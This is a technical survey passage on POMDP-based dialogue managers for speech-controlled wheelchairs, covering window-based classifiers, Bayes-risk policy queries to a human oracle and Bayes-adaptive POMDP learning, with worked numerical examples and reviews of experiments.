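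Dialogues with the chair vary in length, since a user usually has to repeat "turn left" but not "stop". After a "stop", a window of four pairs may consist mostly of speech from earlier tasks, unrelated to what the user wants now. The SVM can only learn to ignore that speech by training on examples of "stop" after many different histories. If the chair had seven possible observations and seven actions, there would be 49 possible pairs, 2,401 windows of two pairs and almost 5.8 million windows of four.

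A short window has the opposite problem. Suppose the two-direction chair asks three times and hears "right", "left", "left". The first two answers cancel out, leaving the belief in left at 0.85, so the chair should ask again. If it had asked only twice and heard "left" both times, the belief would be 0.97 and the chair should turn. The last two pairs are the same in both cases, so an SVM that sees only those pairs has to choose the same action.

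The belief avoids both problems because the transition model determines how long old evidence counts. Evidence accumulates while the chair asks questions and stops affecting the belief once the chair completes the task.

Fixed windows can still work well when old information fades quickly. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (Kara and Yüksel, 2020) gives conditions under which the loss from using a window shrinks exponentially as the window grows. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) adds a bound on the data the learner needs, which grows exponentially with the window. It assumes that any state can follow any other after every action, which is false if the user never changes their mind while the chair is asking questions. If the user has a 5% chance of changing their mind between utterances, the assumption holds,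 but the guarantee is weak. The bound on the loss halves only once every 46 pairs added to the window, while each added pair multiplies the data required by about 400. In practice, a window may do much better than these worst-case figures.

More powerful classifiers still struggle with long histories. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies by imitation on tasks that require memory, such as entering a seven-digit password on buttons that change places between attempts. They argue that demonstrations cannot cover all possible histories, because the number of histories grows exponentially with length. In one test, they also trained the policy to predict how many buttons it had pressed. It made better predictions on new expert demonstrations, but its success rate at entering the password fell from 56% to 19%. They instead give the policy only a few key moments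 from the history, such as each button press. Like a belief, these moments summarize what matters for the next action.

Atrash and Pineau's comparison doesn't isolate the advantage of a belief over a window, though there are good reasons to expect one on the wheelchair. The POMDPs started with the correct rewards and transitions, tied parameters and a prior built from the true observation model, while the SVMs started with none of these. Part of the gap must come from this head start, and the experiment can't show how much. Atrash and Pineau could have trained the SVMs on dialogues simulated from the same prior, or cut the window off at the last completed task. They acknowledge that task-specific rules could handle the changing length. A recurrent network would also have been a stronger model-free competitor, because it carries an internal state forward and doesn't depend on a fixed window.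 *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) cites two such systems for robots.

The test also didn't expose either method to the effects of its own mistakes, because the oracle chose every action. In use, a wrong action would change what the user said next and could lead to a dialogue unlike any in the training data. A method can match an expert's choices closely and still fail under these conditions. In the robot experiments in *WorldToken* (2026), lengthening the history from five steps to ten brought the policy's predictions closer to the expert's actions, but the robot completed the task less often.

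## Letting the robot ask which action is right

Atrash and Pineau learned the rewards and the observation model in separate experiments, with an oracle that answered at every step. A new wheelchair may have several parts of its model wrong at once, and its user will not want to answer at every step. *Spoken Language Interaction with Model Uncertainty* (Doshi and Roy, 2008) describes a dialogue manager for another speech-controlled wheelchair, at MIT, that learns transitions, observations and rewards together. It asks for help only when every action looks too risky. Doshi-Velez and colleagues later extended the method to POMDPs in general, improved the inference and analysed how well the method can perform.

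### A chair that asks for scores

In *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management*, Doshi and Roy (2007) tested the project's first learner, a passive one, on requests for five destinations. The wheelchair can ask where the user wants to go, confirm one destination, drive to one, or do nothing, and the user enters a numerical reward for what it did. The wheelchair keeps a Gaussian distribution over each reward and Dirichlet counts for the transitions and observations. After each dialogue, it estimates what the user wanted, updates these distributions and refines its plan.

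To plan, the chair replaces every unknown number with its mean and solves the resulting POMDP. Doshi and Roy argue that this maximises the expected reward if the chair learns nothing further. The argument works for a single step but not for several, because an unknown accuracy stays the same from one hearing to the next. Planning with means therefore makes the chair slightly overconfident. Suppose the recogniser's accuracy is either 70% or 100%, with equal probability. The mean, 85%, gives a belief of 0.97 after two hearings of "left". Averaging over the two possibilities gives only 0.94, because a recogniser that makes one mistake is more likely to make another.

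The passive learner still did better than a chair that kept its initial model. In simulation, its initial model put accuracy after a general question at 70% when the true value was 50%, and the penalty for a wrong destination at 50 when the true value was 500. Its performance improved over 60 dialogues despite these errors. In a test with one user and 36 dialogues, the mean reward was 37.2 with learning and −16.9 without. Much of the gain came from new words. The user called the parking lot "the deck", which the designers had not linked to any destination, and the mean reward for parking-lot requests was 49.1 with learning and −187.7 without. For information-desk requests, the mean reward was lower with learning (−35.8) than without (39.0), which Doshi and Roy attribute to a single outlier.

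Doshi and Roy report in *Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement* that it was often difficult to explain to people in their laboratory which scores would produce the behaviour they wanted, and that entering the scores was tedious.

A passive learner can also fail to correct a wrong estimate. Suppose a general question ("Where do you want to go?") carries a penalty of 1, a confirmation ("Do you want to go to the printer?") carries a penalty of 3, and both are equally informative. The designer sets the confirmation penalty correctly but guesses 10 for the general question. The chair therefore always confirms. The user scores each confirmation at −3, as expected, and the chair never receives the score that would correct the other estimate. Giving the guess of 10 a very wide distribution would not help, because the planner uses only the mean. If the designer had guessed too small a penalty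 instead, the chair would have asked the general question and received a score that corrected the guess.

Doshi and Roy (2007), in a symposium paper of the same title, measured this effect in simulation. The passive learner reached a median reward of 85 when its initial values were good, but its median reward was still 26.5 after 120 trials when they were poor.

### From hypothetical questions to policy queries

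One remedy is to treat the unknown model as part of the hidden state, so that the planner accounts for the value of learning about the model when it chooses an action. Doshi and Roy solved this larger POMDP for four possible users, who minded wrong destinations either a little or a lot, and wrong confirmations either a little or a lot. With 48 possible users, standard solvers no longer found good plans.

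In the four-user version, the chair could also ask about its own behaviour, so the user didn't have to enter scores. It asked hypothetical questions, such as whether it should still confirm a destination when it was 90% certain. One volunteer agreed that the chair should list options whenever it didn't know where to go. The chair then asked six confirmation questions before it set off, partly because it failed to recognise a hesitant "yes" to the second. People may not foresee what such an answer will lead to, and Atrash and Pineau raised the same objection to asking about outcomes that users have never experienced.

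In the 2008 system, the chair instead asks about the present situation. Doshi and Roy call this a meta-query, and it was later called a policy query. When the chair is fairly sure, it says "I think you definitely want me to go to the printer" and asks whether it should go. When it is less sure, it says so before asking the same question. A cautious user can say yes when the chair is fairly sure and no when it is less sure. The wording matters because this method, like Atrash and Pineau's for rewards, needs an oracle who takes the chair's uncertainty into account.

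### When to ask

The chair represents its uncertainty about the model with a set of sampled POMDPs, each with a weight $w_i$ that stands for its probability. Let $Q_i(b,a)$ be the expected return, according to model $i$, from taking action $a$ in belief $b$ and acting optimally afterwards. The Bayes risk of an action is the return the robot expects to lose by choosing it, averaged over the models:

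$$\text{BR}(a) = \sum_i w_i \left[\, Q_i(b_i, a_i^*) - Q_i(b_i, a) \,\right]$$

Here $b_i$ is the belief that model $i$ computes from the dialogue so far, and $a_i^*$ is the best action in that belief. (Doshi-Velez and colleagues write the losses as negative numbers.) The robot finds the action with the lowest Bayes risk. If that risk is greater than the cost of a query, $\xi$, the robot asks the oracle what to do. Otherwise it takes the action.

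Suppose the wheelchair has three equally likely models of its user and has heard something that might be "printer". Under the first two models, the user would be happy for it to drive to the printer at once, and asking for confirmation would waste a little time. Under the third, driving there now would be a serious mistake.

| Action | Loss in model 1 | Loss in model 2 | Loss in model 3 | Bayes risk |
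|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 0 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Confirm | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 |

The penalty for a query is 1, which is less than 1.33, so the chair asks. A majority vote would have made it drive. MEDUSA, which follows one sampled model at random, would have made it drive two times out of three. In simulated dialogues with known rewards, Doshi and Roy found that choosing the least risky action worked better than following a randomly chosen model.

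Suppose the oracle answers "confirm", and the chair assumes that any answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. Confirming is the best action under the third model, so that model's weight is multiplied by 0.7, while the weights of the other two are multiplied by 0.3. After rescaling, the third model has a weight of 0.54. The risk of confirming falls to 0.92, less than the penalty for a query, so the next time this situation comes up the chair confirms without asking.

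If the oracle had answered "drive", the third model's weight would have fallen to 0.18, leaving a risk of 10.6 for driving and 1.65 for confirming. The chair would ask again next time. It would need four "drive" answers in a row before it drove without asking, but only one "confirm" before it confirmed. The asymmetry is sensible when the penalty is 60 for one mistake and 2 for the other, but it relies on treating the four answers as independent. If the user answers "drive" because they know what they said and have forgotten that the chair may lack this information, all four answers contain the same error.

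The rule is also short-sighted, because it compares the penalty for a query only with the expected loss from the next action. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that this amounts to assuming that the robot will learn the true model immediately afterwards. After the single "confirm", there is still a 46% chance that the user would rather the chair drove, in which case every later confirmation carries a penalty of 2. Over months of use, another query or two would be worthwhile. The robot still asks ordinary questions about what the user wants, because the plan for each sampled model accounts for that uncertainty, but it never chooses an ordinary action to learn about the model.

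The rule is designed to prevent mistakes that lead to large losses, so the chair in the earlier example, which wrongly expects a penalty of 10 for a general question, may keep making the smaller mistake of always confirming. It will stop only if the expected loss from always confirming is greater than the penalty for a query.

### Learning from the answers

The robot has two kinds of evidence about a model $m$: the history $h$ of its actions and observations, and the set $\Psi$ of policy queries with their answers. Bayes' rule combines them:

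$$p(m \mid h, \Psi) \propto p(\Psi \mid m)\; p(h \mid m)\; p(m)$$

A policy depends on all the parameters at once, so each answer links the rewards to the observation model. The resulting posterior has no convenient formula, so Doshi-Velez and colleagues approximate it by periodically drawing new models and weighting them.

The first step is to draw transition and observation probabilities that fit the history, using a method called forward filtering, backward sampling. Starting from a guess at the probabilities, the method runs the belief update forwards through the history. It then draws a final state from the last belief and works backwards, drawing each earlier state in proportion to its probability at that time multiplied by the chance of moving from it to the state already drawn. This gives one complete guess at the hidden states, so the method can count transitions and observations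 as if the states were known. It draws new probabilities from Dirichlet distributions with those counts, then repeats the process several times.

For example, suppose the two-direction chair starts with counts of 8.5 correct hearings and 1.5 errors, and hears "left" twice for one wish. With a starting accuracy of 85%, the sampled wish is "left" in 97% of draws. Each of these draws adds two correct hearings, which raises the mean accuracy to 0.875. In the other 3%, the sampled wish is "right", which adds two errors and lowers the mean to 0.71. Expectation-maximization would instead add 1.94 correct hearings and 0.06 errors every time. Sampling treats the two hearings as either both correct or both errors, and the spread of the sampled models reflects how uncertain the robot should be.

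The history contains no rewards, so the robot has to propose them another way. Doshi-Velez and colleagues assume that every reward takes one of a fixed list of values. The robot draws some reward functions from the prior and others from a version of the prior shifted towards the average of its previous models, with random variation added. It uses the shifted version more often when its best previous model matches more of the oracle's past answers. If that model disagreed with 20% of the answers, 80% of the proposals would come from the shifted version.

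The last step weights each complete model by how well it agrees with the oracle. The robot solves the model, replays the history up to each past query and checks which action the model would have chosen. Let $p_e$ be the probability that the correct model disagrees with an answer, either because the oracle slipped or because the solver was inaccurate. A model that disagrees with $k$ of $n$ answers then gets a weight proportional to

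$$p_e^{\,k}\,(1-p_e)^{\,n-k}$$

Doshi-Velez and colleagues set $p_e$ to 0.3. In places they also use the symbol for the probability of agreement, but a 0.3 probability of agreement would favour models that contradict the oracle.

With this weighting, an uninformative answer has no effect, which fixes one of the problems with Atrash and Pineau's update. If every sampled model would have given the same answer as the oracle, every weight is multiplied by 0.7, and rescaling restores the previous weights. However, a repeated answer still counts as new evidence, as the four "drive" answers did.

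The printed formula for the weights does not correct for the shifted proposals. Drawing models from a convenient distribution and correcting with weights is called importance sampling, and it works only if the weights account for the whole difference between that distribution and the posterior. For example, if the robot proposes some reward function twice as often as the prior would, it should halve that model's weight. Because the shift comes from models that agreed with earlier answers, the printed formula counts those answers twice, once in the proposal and again in the weight. The robot could then become too certain about the rewards and ask too few questions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that the weights do correct for the proposal, so their program may have included a term missing from the printed formula.

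### Why the answers can't be hard constraints

Setting $p_e$ to zero, which discards every model that contradicts an answer, would be simpler but fails because the remaining models can occupy only a tiny part of the possible range. Doshi-Velez and colleagues show that this sometimes happened after 25 interactions in a tiger problem with only two unknown numbers, the penalty for opening the tiger's door and the accuracy of listening.

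With more unknowns, a small set of samples would miss the models that fit all of the oracle's answers. If each answer ruled out half of the remaining models, about one in a thousand would survive ten answers, and a fresh set of 50 samples would have only a 5% chance of including one. Ruling models out completely would also mean that a single mistake by the oracle eliminated the correct model permanently. With an assumed error rate $p_e$ of 0.3, a mistake only reduces the correct model's weight to three-sevenths of what it would have been after a correct answer, and later answers can make up for it.

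A drawback of counting disagreements is that they all carry the same weight. A model that would have the robot ask one unnecessary question loses as much weight as one that would have it drive in the wrong direction. Doshi-Velez and colleagues considered grading models by how much return their choices would lose under the true model. This gives a much smoother measure, but they found that it took too much computation for all but the smallest problems.

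### What the guarantees cover

Doshi-Velez and colleagues derive a lower bound on the robot's performance. They suppose that at each step, its action is within $\xi$ of the best one with probability $1-\delta$. With probability $\delta$ the risk estimate is wrong and anything can happen. In the worst case, the robot enters a state it can never leave and receives the lowest possible reward, $R_{\min}$, forever. If $V^*$ is the optimal expected return, the robot's expected return $V'$ satisfies

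$$V' > \eta\left(V^* - \frac{\xi}{1-\gamma}\right) + (1-\eta)\,\frac{R_{\min}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \eta = \frac{(1-\delta)(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

The first part is the return of a robot that loses $\xi$ at every step, and the second is the return of a robot stuck in the worst state. The bound also assumes that the oracle is right and that the true model was drawn from the robot's prior.

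The two-direction chair shows how loose the bound is. With its original rewards and a discount factor of 0.95, the optimal return is about 19.4. If each query has a reward of −1, the first part of the bound subtracts 20 from that, so the bound is slightly negative even when the risk estimate never fails. With one failure in a thousand steps, it drops to about −40, which is lower than the −20 a chair would get by asking questions forever and never moving. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect real performance to be much better because most problems have no inescapable worst state, and a wheelchair can usually turn round.

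To guarantee a given failure rate, the robot also needs enough sampled models. For this chair, their formula gives about seven million to estimate the risk to within 1 with 95% confidence, even with a perfect solver. For their benchmarks, it gives more than 3,000, although 50 produced good results. The formula also assumes that the samples are independent, and those from forward filtering, backward sampling are not.

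They also argue that the robot will make only a finite number of queries. It asks only when its models differ on the best action, since an action that is best under all of them would have no risk. Whatever the oracle answers, the robot can discard at least one model. If there are finitely many models, the queries must eventually run out.

Continuous rewards allow infinitely many models, but many of them are practically the same. Changing every reward by less than $(1-\gamma)\xi$ changes the value of any policy by less than $\xi$, so the robot can treat such models as one. In the 2008 first version of the work, Doshi-Velez and colleagues use this bound to count the reward functions that the robot needs to distinguish. For the two-direction chair with three unknown rewards, the count is about ten billion, which is finite but doesn't help estimate how many questions a user would have to answer.

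The argument also assumes that the robot discards models, but when $p_e$ is 0.3 it only reduces their weights. Consistent answers would still push the weight of a wrong model towards zero, so the queries probably do stop eventually, but the proof doesn't cover this case.

### Tests with a simulated expert

Doshi-Velez and colleagues tested the method on six standard problems, from the two-state tiger problem to Follow, which has 26 states. The robot started with 50 models drawn from a flat prior, so it knew nothing about the transitions, observations or rewards except the list of possible reward values. This is a harder starting point than Atrash and Pineau's prior, which was built from the true model. They ran each problem ten times for 5,000 interactions, with new models every 100 interactions. The oracle was a more accurate solution of the true POMDP, and each query carried a penalty of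 1.

They compared this active learner with a passive one that learned transitions and observations in the same way but never asked queries. By the end, the active learner's reward was 60 higher in the tiger problem and 125 higher in gridworld, a navigation problem with 25 states. It performed well from the start because the oracle told it what to do whenever it was unsure, and it generally asked fewer queries over time. But in the shuttle problem, the passive learner nearly caught up.

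These gains are over a passive learner that never received any information about the rewards and kept drawing them from the prior, so it could not learn the task. The comparison shows that the robot can learn about the rewards from the oracle's answers, but not that Bayes risk is a good way to choose when to ask. Testing that would require a comparison with a learner that made the same number of queries at random times, or all of them at the beginning.

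The corresponding gains in the 2008 version were 16.4 and 80.6. Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute the improvement to better inference, but the priors had also changed. The 2008 learners started with priors biased towards the true transitions and observations, and removing that bias may have hurt the passive learner more than the active one.

Learning the dynamics without the rewards can even be harmful. In the 2008 gridworld test, Doshi-Velez and colleagues found that the passive learner's reward was 102 below optimal, compared with 33 below for a robot that learned nothing and 21 below for the active learner. They don't explain the passive result, but a robot that has learned the dynamics and has the wrong goal may reach the wrong place more reliably.

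Rewards were the hardest part to infer. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say they could have learned transitions and observations for larger problems, but that learning rewards from policy queries alone was starting to become intractable. From each answer, the robot learns only that one action was better than the others in one situation, which many reward functions can explain. The robot has to solve a whole POMDP to check whether a proposed reward function is one of them. Problems that require a specific sequence of moves were especially difficult, and performance sometimes dipped midway through learning. In 2008 the method had also failed on Hallway, a navigation problem with 57 states. The robot was still querying the oracle at nearly every step after 50 repetitions, until the researchers told it which states could follow which.

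### Four people and a wheelchair's dialogue manager

The 2012 experiments involved no people, but Doshi and Roy had already tried the method with four users. Each held 12 to 15 dialogues with the system over 20 to 25 minutes. The POMDP had 10 states, 21 actions and 38 observations, which were keywords in the recogniser's output. The designers linked one keyword strongly to each state and left the remaining keywords equally likely in every state. Fifteen sampled models were enough for this application.

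The system completed all 57 dialogues without trying to drive anyone to the wrong place. It made at least one policy query in 79% of the dialogues in the first half of the sessions and 48% in the second half. The queries also became rarer as people repeated a request:

| Request for the same place | Dialogues | With a policy query |
|---|---|---|
| First | 29 | 22 (76%) |
| Second | 15 | 11 (73%) |
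| Third | 8 | 2 (25%) |

The drop from the second request to the third is significant at the 5% level, though it is based on eight dialogues. Doshi and Roy say that the trials were too small for strong conclusions and that they couldn't separate the effect of learning from the effect of the system's novelty wearing off.

Doshi's (2007) master's thesis, also titled *Efficient Model Learning for Dialog Management*, describes what seems to be the same test, with the same number of keywords and several of the same dialogues, but its totals differ, at 70 dialogues and two wrong actions. All four users were graduate students in the laboratory, including Doshi. They spoke to a desktop computer because the wheelchair's own computer needed about seven seconds to choose each action. The system learned only three rewards to save computation, and it penalized a wrong movement as much as wrong information,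 such as the wrong time.

The thesis gives another reason the queries became rarer. To make the system less frustrating, Doshi started the penalty for a query at 1 and raised it by 1.5 after each one, so after six queries the system would accept an expected loss of 10 before it asked again. Doshi and Roy described the penalty as fixed in 2008, so the increase may not apply to the 57 dialogues. If it does, the queries would have become rarer even if the system had learned nothing.

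The transcripts are better evidence that the system learned. When one user asked for "the forecast", a word with no link to any state, the system made a policy query and the user chose "show weather". The next time it heard the word, it asked "Do you want the weather?" without help. Another user often called the coffee machine area "the kitchen", and the recogniser tended to transcribe "coffee" as "copy". The system eventually confirmed the coffee machine after hearing both "kitchen" and "copy", and still confirmed the copy machine when it heard "copy" alone. The robot can therefore use policy queries to learn about its observations as well as its rewards, because the models consistent with the user's answer link the new word to the right state.

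One user always told the system to act at once rather than confirm, so it gradually stopped confirming. When the user then said "Take me to Nick's office", the speech recogniser mostly returned "meeting" in place of "me to Nick", and the system announced that it was going to the meeting room. This annoyed the user, who had asked quite clearly. The user had answered the system's questions knowing what the request was, so the system learned to rely on a recogniser that often got the request wrong.

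The screen did little to help users avoid this mistake. It replaced the wording that signalled how certain the system was with "I'm confused. What action should I take now?" above a list of every possible action. Doshi had coached the users to choose what they would want in the system's position, but they found it hard to tell what it was confused about. Several of them opened a debugging window to see the recogniser's output. They suggested limiting the list to the few actions the system was seriously considering, and Doshi planned to add this to later tests.

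## Planning while the model is still being learned

Doshi-Velez and colleagues' robot can ask an oracle about its model, but it never takes an ordinary action to learn, even when doing so would help. Suppose the two-direction chair can listen through a headset that is right 80% of the time, or through a new microphone that is equally likely to be right 95% or 60% of the time. The microphone's average accuracy is 77.5%, so a robot that plans with averages will always use the headset and never find out how good the microphone is. If the microphone is the good one, a few trials could reduce the number of questions the user answers on every later turn from about 4.8 to about 2.2.

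*Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, 2007) made this trade-off part of the planning problem, and *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2011) developed the theory and added experiments. Most other methods first estimate a single model and then plan with it. Zhang and colleagues divide these into likelihood-based methods, such as expectation-maximization, and spectral methods, which recover the model from correlations between successive observations. The Bayes-adaptive POMDP instead gives the planner all the models the robot still considers possible, and it needs no oracle.

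### Adding the counts to the hidden state

The idea comes from problems in which the robot can see the state and so can count every transition. Ross and colleagues call the current state together with the counts so far a hyperstate. Each action changes the state and adds one to a count, so planning over hyperstates automatically takes into account what the robot will learn. Recent methods such as *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still use this fully observed version. The first plans with models learned from recorded data, and the second replaces the reward with a logical description of the task.

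When the state is hidden, the robot doesn't know which count to increase. There is still one correct set of counts, the one that somebody who knew all the user's wishes would have written down. Ross and colleagues treat these counts as more hidden variables, which the robot tracks with its belief just as it tracks the user's wish. A hyperstate is now $(s, \phi, \psi)$, where $\phi$ holds the transition counts and $\psi$ the observation counts. After action $a$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ and observing $o$ is

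$$\Pr(s', o \mid s, \phi, \psi, a) = \frac{\phi^a_{ss'}}{\sum_{x} \phi^a_{sx}} \cdot \frac{\psi^a_{s'o}}{\sum_{z} \psi^a_{s'z}}$$

and the counts $\phi^a_{ss'}$ and $\psi^a_{s'o}$ each go up by one. The two fractions are the means of the Dirichlet distributions. Nothing in this formula is unknown, so the result is an ordinary POMDP with a known model, although it has infinitely many states because the counts can grow forever.

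Ross and colleagues assume that the reward function is known, reasoning that the user generally specifies it, though a programmer is more likely to do this than a wheelchair passenger. They say that the method extends easily to unknown rewards by adding reward parameters to the hyperstate and updating them whenever the robot observes a reward. But a wheelchair would observe a reward only if the user entered a score, which Doshi and Roy's users found tedious and difficult.

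### How one set of counts becomes several

Ross and colleagues test the method on the tiger problem with unknown hearing accuracy, which is the same as the two-direction chair. For each wish, the prior has five correct hearings and three errors, which gives an expected accuracy of 62.5% instead of the true 85%. Suppose the chair hears "left" twice for the first wish, turns, and then hears "right" for the next one. In the table, each pair of counts gives the number of times the chair has heard "left" and "right" for that wish:

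| Heard so far | Present wish | Counts for "wants left" | Counts for "wants right" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | left | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 0.50 |
| | right | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 0.50 |
| "left" | left | 6, 3 | 3, 5 | 0.63 |
| | right | 5, 3 | 4, 5 | 0.38 |
| "left", "left" | left | 7, 3 | 3, 5 | 0.71 |
| | right | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0.29 |
| "left", "left", turn, "right" | left | 7, 4 | 3, 5 | 0.24 |
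| | right | 7, 3 | 3, 6 | 0.49 |
| | left | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0.12 |
| | right | 5, 3 | 5, 6 | 0.16 |

The first "left" splits the single set of counts in two, because the chair heard correctly if the user wants left and misheard if the user wants right. The chair multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of hearing "left" under it, 5/8 or 3/8, and rescales. For the second "left" it uses the updated counts, so the chances are 6/9 and 4/9, and the belief in left rises to 0.71. Using the mean accuracy of 62.5% both times, as Doshi and Roy's first learner would, gives a slightly overconfident 0.74.

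After the turn, the user forms a new wish and each set of counts splits again. The update uses only observations, not rewards, so it still doesn't establish whether the turn was right. A groan from the user would affect the update only if the designers had included it as an observation.

The prior also links each word to a wish. If all four counts started at 4, the belief would stay at 0.5 no matter how often the chair listened.

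After $t$ steps, up to $|S|^{t+1}$ hyperstates can have non-zero probability. That is about two million for two states and 20 steps, and about 244 million for a wheelchair with 25 possible intentions after five steps. The two-direction chair reaches far fewer hyperstates than this limit, because the user's wish stays the same while the chair asks questions and because different histories can lead to the same counts. If the chair hears each of ten users once, five saying "left" and five saying "right", there are 1,024 possible sequences of wishes but only 36 different sets of counts.

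### Keeping the problem small enough to solve

The simplest remedy is to do the exact update at each step, keep only the $K$ most probable hyperstates and rescale their probabilities. With $K = 2$, the chair in the table would keep the hypotheses with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.24, which become 0.68 and 0.32. Both hypotheses assume that the first user wanted left. If that user really wanted right and the chair misheard twice, the correct counts are permanently lost, and the chair's estimate of its hearing accuracy will always be slightly too high.

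This hardly matters in the tiger problem, where Ross and colleagues found that keeping the two most probable hyperstates worked well, and much better than keeping 64 drawn at random. A third method keeps the hyperstates that best preserve the expected return. It did as well as keeping the most probable ones on the tiger problem, and each of these two methods did better on one harder problem.

One of those was Follow, a simulated task in which a robot has to stay close to a person. On each trial, one of two people appears, and the robot can tell which one only from how they move. It sees the person's relative position 80% of the time and otherwise sees nothing. It gets a reward of 1 for being in the same cell as the person and −20 for losing them. The robot knows its own movements, its sensor and the rewards, but not how often each person steps in each direction. Choosing 16 hyperstates by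 expected return worked much better here than randomly sampling 64, which gave no improvement over the prior.

The most probable hyperstates worked better in RockSample, where a robot learns how reliable its sensor is while collecting rocks. With 16 of them, the robot earned as much after 50 trials as one that knew the true model. With an overconfident prior, which counted one error and 16 correct readings, the robot made mistakes at first and took about 80 trials to catch up.

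Ross and colleagues also prove that the infinite problem has a finite approximation. Once the counts are large, adding one hardly changes the probabilities, so the robot can stop counting at some limit without losing much. But for the two-direction chair with a discount factor of 0.95, keeping the value of a given plan accurate to within 1 at each step requires letting the counts for each distribution total up to nearly nine million. Ross and colleagues don't use this approximation to plan.

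The robot plans online. Before each action, it builds a tree of everything it could do and observe over the next few steps, updates the counts along each branch, and takes the action with the best expected return. For the two-direction chair, each step has three actions and two observations, so looking three steps ahead gives 216 branches. For a 25-task wheelchair with 29 actions and 25 observations, two steps give about 526,000 branches and three give about 381 million.

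Such a short search loses much of the advantage of the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, because the robot accounts for learning only if the benefit arrives within two or three steps. In the microphone example, the chair would need several trials to judge the new microphone and would gain from them over many later turns, so with a three-step search it would probably stay with the headset. *Model Identification Adaptive Control with ρ-POMDP Planning* (2025) uses a possible remedy: a POMDP that also rewards the robot for reducing its uncertainty, so that even a short search gives some value to information. However, not all information is useful, as two of the following experiments show.

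### Four simulated dialogue managers

Png, Pineau and Chaib-draa (2012), in *Building Adaptive Dialogue Systems Via Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, used this approach to learn how a dialogue manager mishears its users, assuming that the transitions and rewards were known. The dialogue manager kept only the most probable hyperstates and searched a few steps ahead, using real-time belief state search to skip branches that could not beat an option it had already evaluated. Suppose the two-direction chair assigns probability 0.5 to each direction, so turning now has an expected reward of −45. Even two correct turns afterwards would add less than 20, whereas asking three times would reduce the reward by less than 3 in total. Once the search has evaluated asking, it can ignore everything that might follow an immediate turn.

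Png and colleagues also tied parameters that they expected to be similar, and compared the results with and without tying.

In an earlier account of the same experiments, Png describes another change, drawing the observation probabilities at random from the Dirichlet distributions instead of using their means. Png hoped this would reduce initial bias and encourage exploration. But the mean gives the exact Bayesian update, so random draws add noise to the belief.

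Png and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each experiment. Each simulation consisted of 100 dialogues, and the counts carried over from one dialogue to the next. The returns varied so much that the researchers left the standard errors off their graphs, so small differences in return mean little.

#### Two rooms

The first task has the same structure, recogniser accuracy and rewards as the two-direction chair task, but here a person sends a robot to the bedroom or the bathroom. The robot starts with four unknown observation probabilities. Setting the two probabilities of hearing correctly equal to each other, and doing the same for the two error probabilities, leaves one accuracy to learn.

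A robot that knew the true accuracy earned 1.72 per dialogue. Without learning, a robot that assumed 65% accuracy earned −3.86, and one that assumed 80% roughly broke even. With learning, the starting guess stopped mattering after about ten dialogues, and tying made learning faster from either guess. MEDUSA made hundreds of queries on the tiger problem, but it had to learn every transition and observation probability, while this robot had to learn only one number.

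#### Tourist information

The second task comes from SACTI-1, a collection of 144 dialogues in which 36 people asked 12 human experts for help through a simulated noisy recogniser. The POMDP derived from it has five states, 14 actions and five observations. Three of the states are things the user may want (transport, places to visit and food), and the other two are the success and failure of the dialogue, with rewards of 50 and −50. The dialogue manager is given the whole model except the 25 observation probabilities for one action, "inform".

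Png and colleagues compared searches of one, two and three steps. The one-step search gave the best estimates of the unknown probabilities, but it earned slightly less than the others and left the manager with a much less accurate belief about what the user wanted. It always chose "inform", so it collected a lot of data about that action. The longer searches usually chose other actions, which gave almost perfect observations and more information about the user. With these searches, the manager didn't need "inform" and so learned less about it.

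The difference in belief accuracy is probably exaggerated, because Png and colleagues scored each simulation by its worst dialogue, and a manager that starts by informing makes its worst errors at the beginning, before it has learned anything. They conclude that belief accuracy is a better measure of learning than parameter accuracy, since it rose and fell with the return.

The one-step search happened to prefer "inform", the action it had the least information about. This wasn't deliberate exploration, because a one-step search doesn't account for the benefit of learning. Png points out that the opposite can also happen, when a poor prior makes a useful action look so bad that the dialogue manager never tries it and so never corrects the prior. Doshi and Roy's first learner had the same problem with its general question. A Bayes-adaptive planner with a long enough search would avoid this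 whenever trying the action was worth it, but a search of two or three steps may not.

#### Handwashing

The third task is the assistant for people with dementia, which watches a person wash their hands and prompts them when they get stuck. It has 180 states, six actions and six observations. Each observation is a position of the person's hand, such as at the tap or the towel. This gives 1,080 observation probabilities even if they don't depend on the assistant's action.

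Png reduced them to 16. The position of the hand depends only on what the person has just done, which has five possible values, and not on how far they have got or how aware they are. The 36 states that share a value therefore share one set of six probabilities. Some of those six are also equal. For example, a person who has just used the towel is about equally unlikely to have a hand in several other places.

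The assistant started with random observation probabilities. Over 100 dialogues, its estimates improved somewhat with tying, though they were still far from the true values, and didn't improve without it. The return didn't improve in either case, because random probabilities already gave as high a return as the correct ones in this task.

Png also reports that removing the observations altogether reduced the return from 16.5 to 12.4, which makes this result more puzzling, because the observations seem to be useful even though their probabilities are not. It isn't clear whether the simulated hand also moved according to the random probabilities. If it did, the test compared two different sensors, each with a correct model, and a random sensor can still provide some information. If it didn't, the assistant did just as well with a wrong model of the real sensor, which is what Png and colleagues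 conclude. Either way, a bonus for reducing uncertainty about these 16 numbers would have made the assistant give up reward to gather information it couldn't use.

#### The SmartWheeler

The last experiment uses the 25-task version of the SmartWheeler, where Png's parameter tying leaves six numbers to estimate instead of 625. The most important is the accuracy for distinctive commands, which is actually 0.97. Png and colleagues tried starting guesses for it from 0.5 to 0.9. The chair could spend up to three seconds planning ahead before each action.

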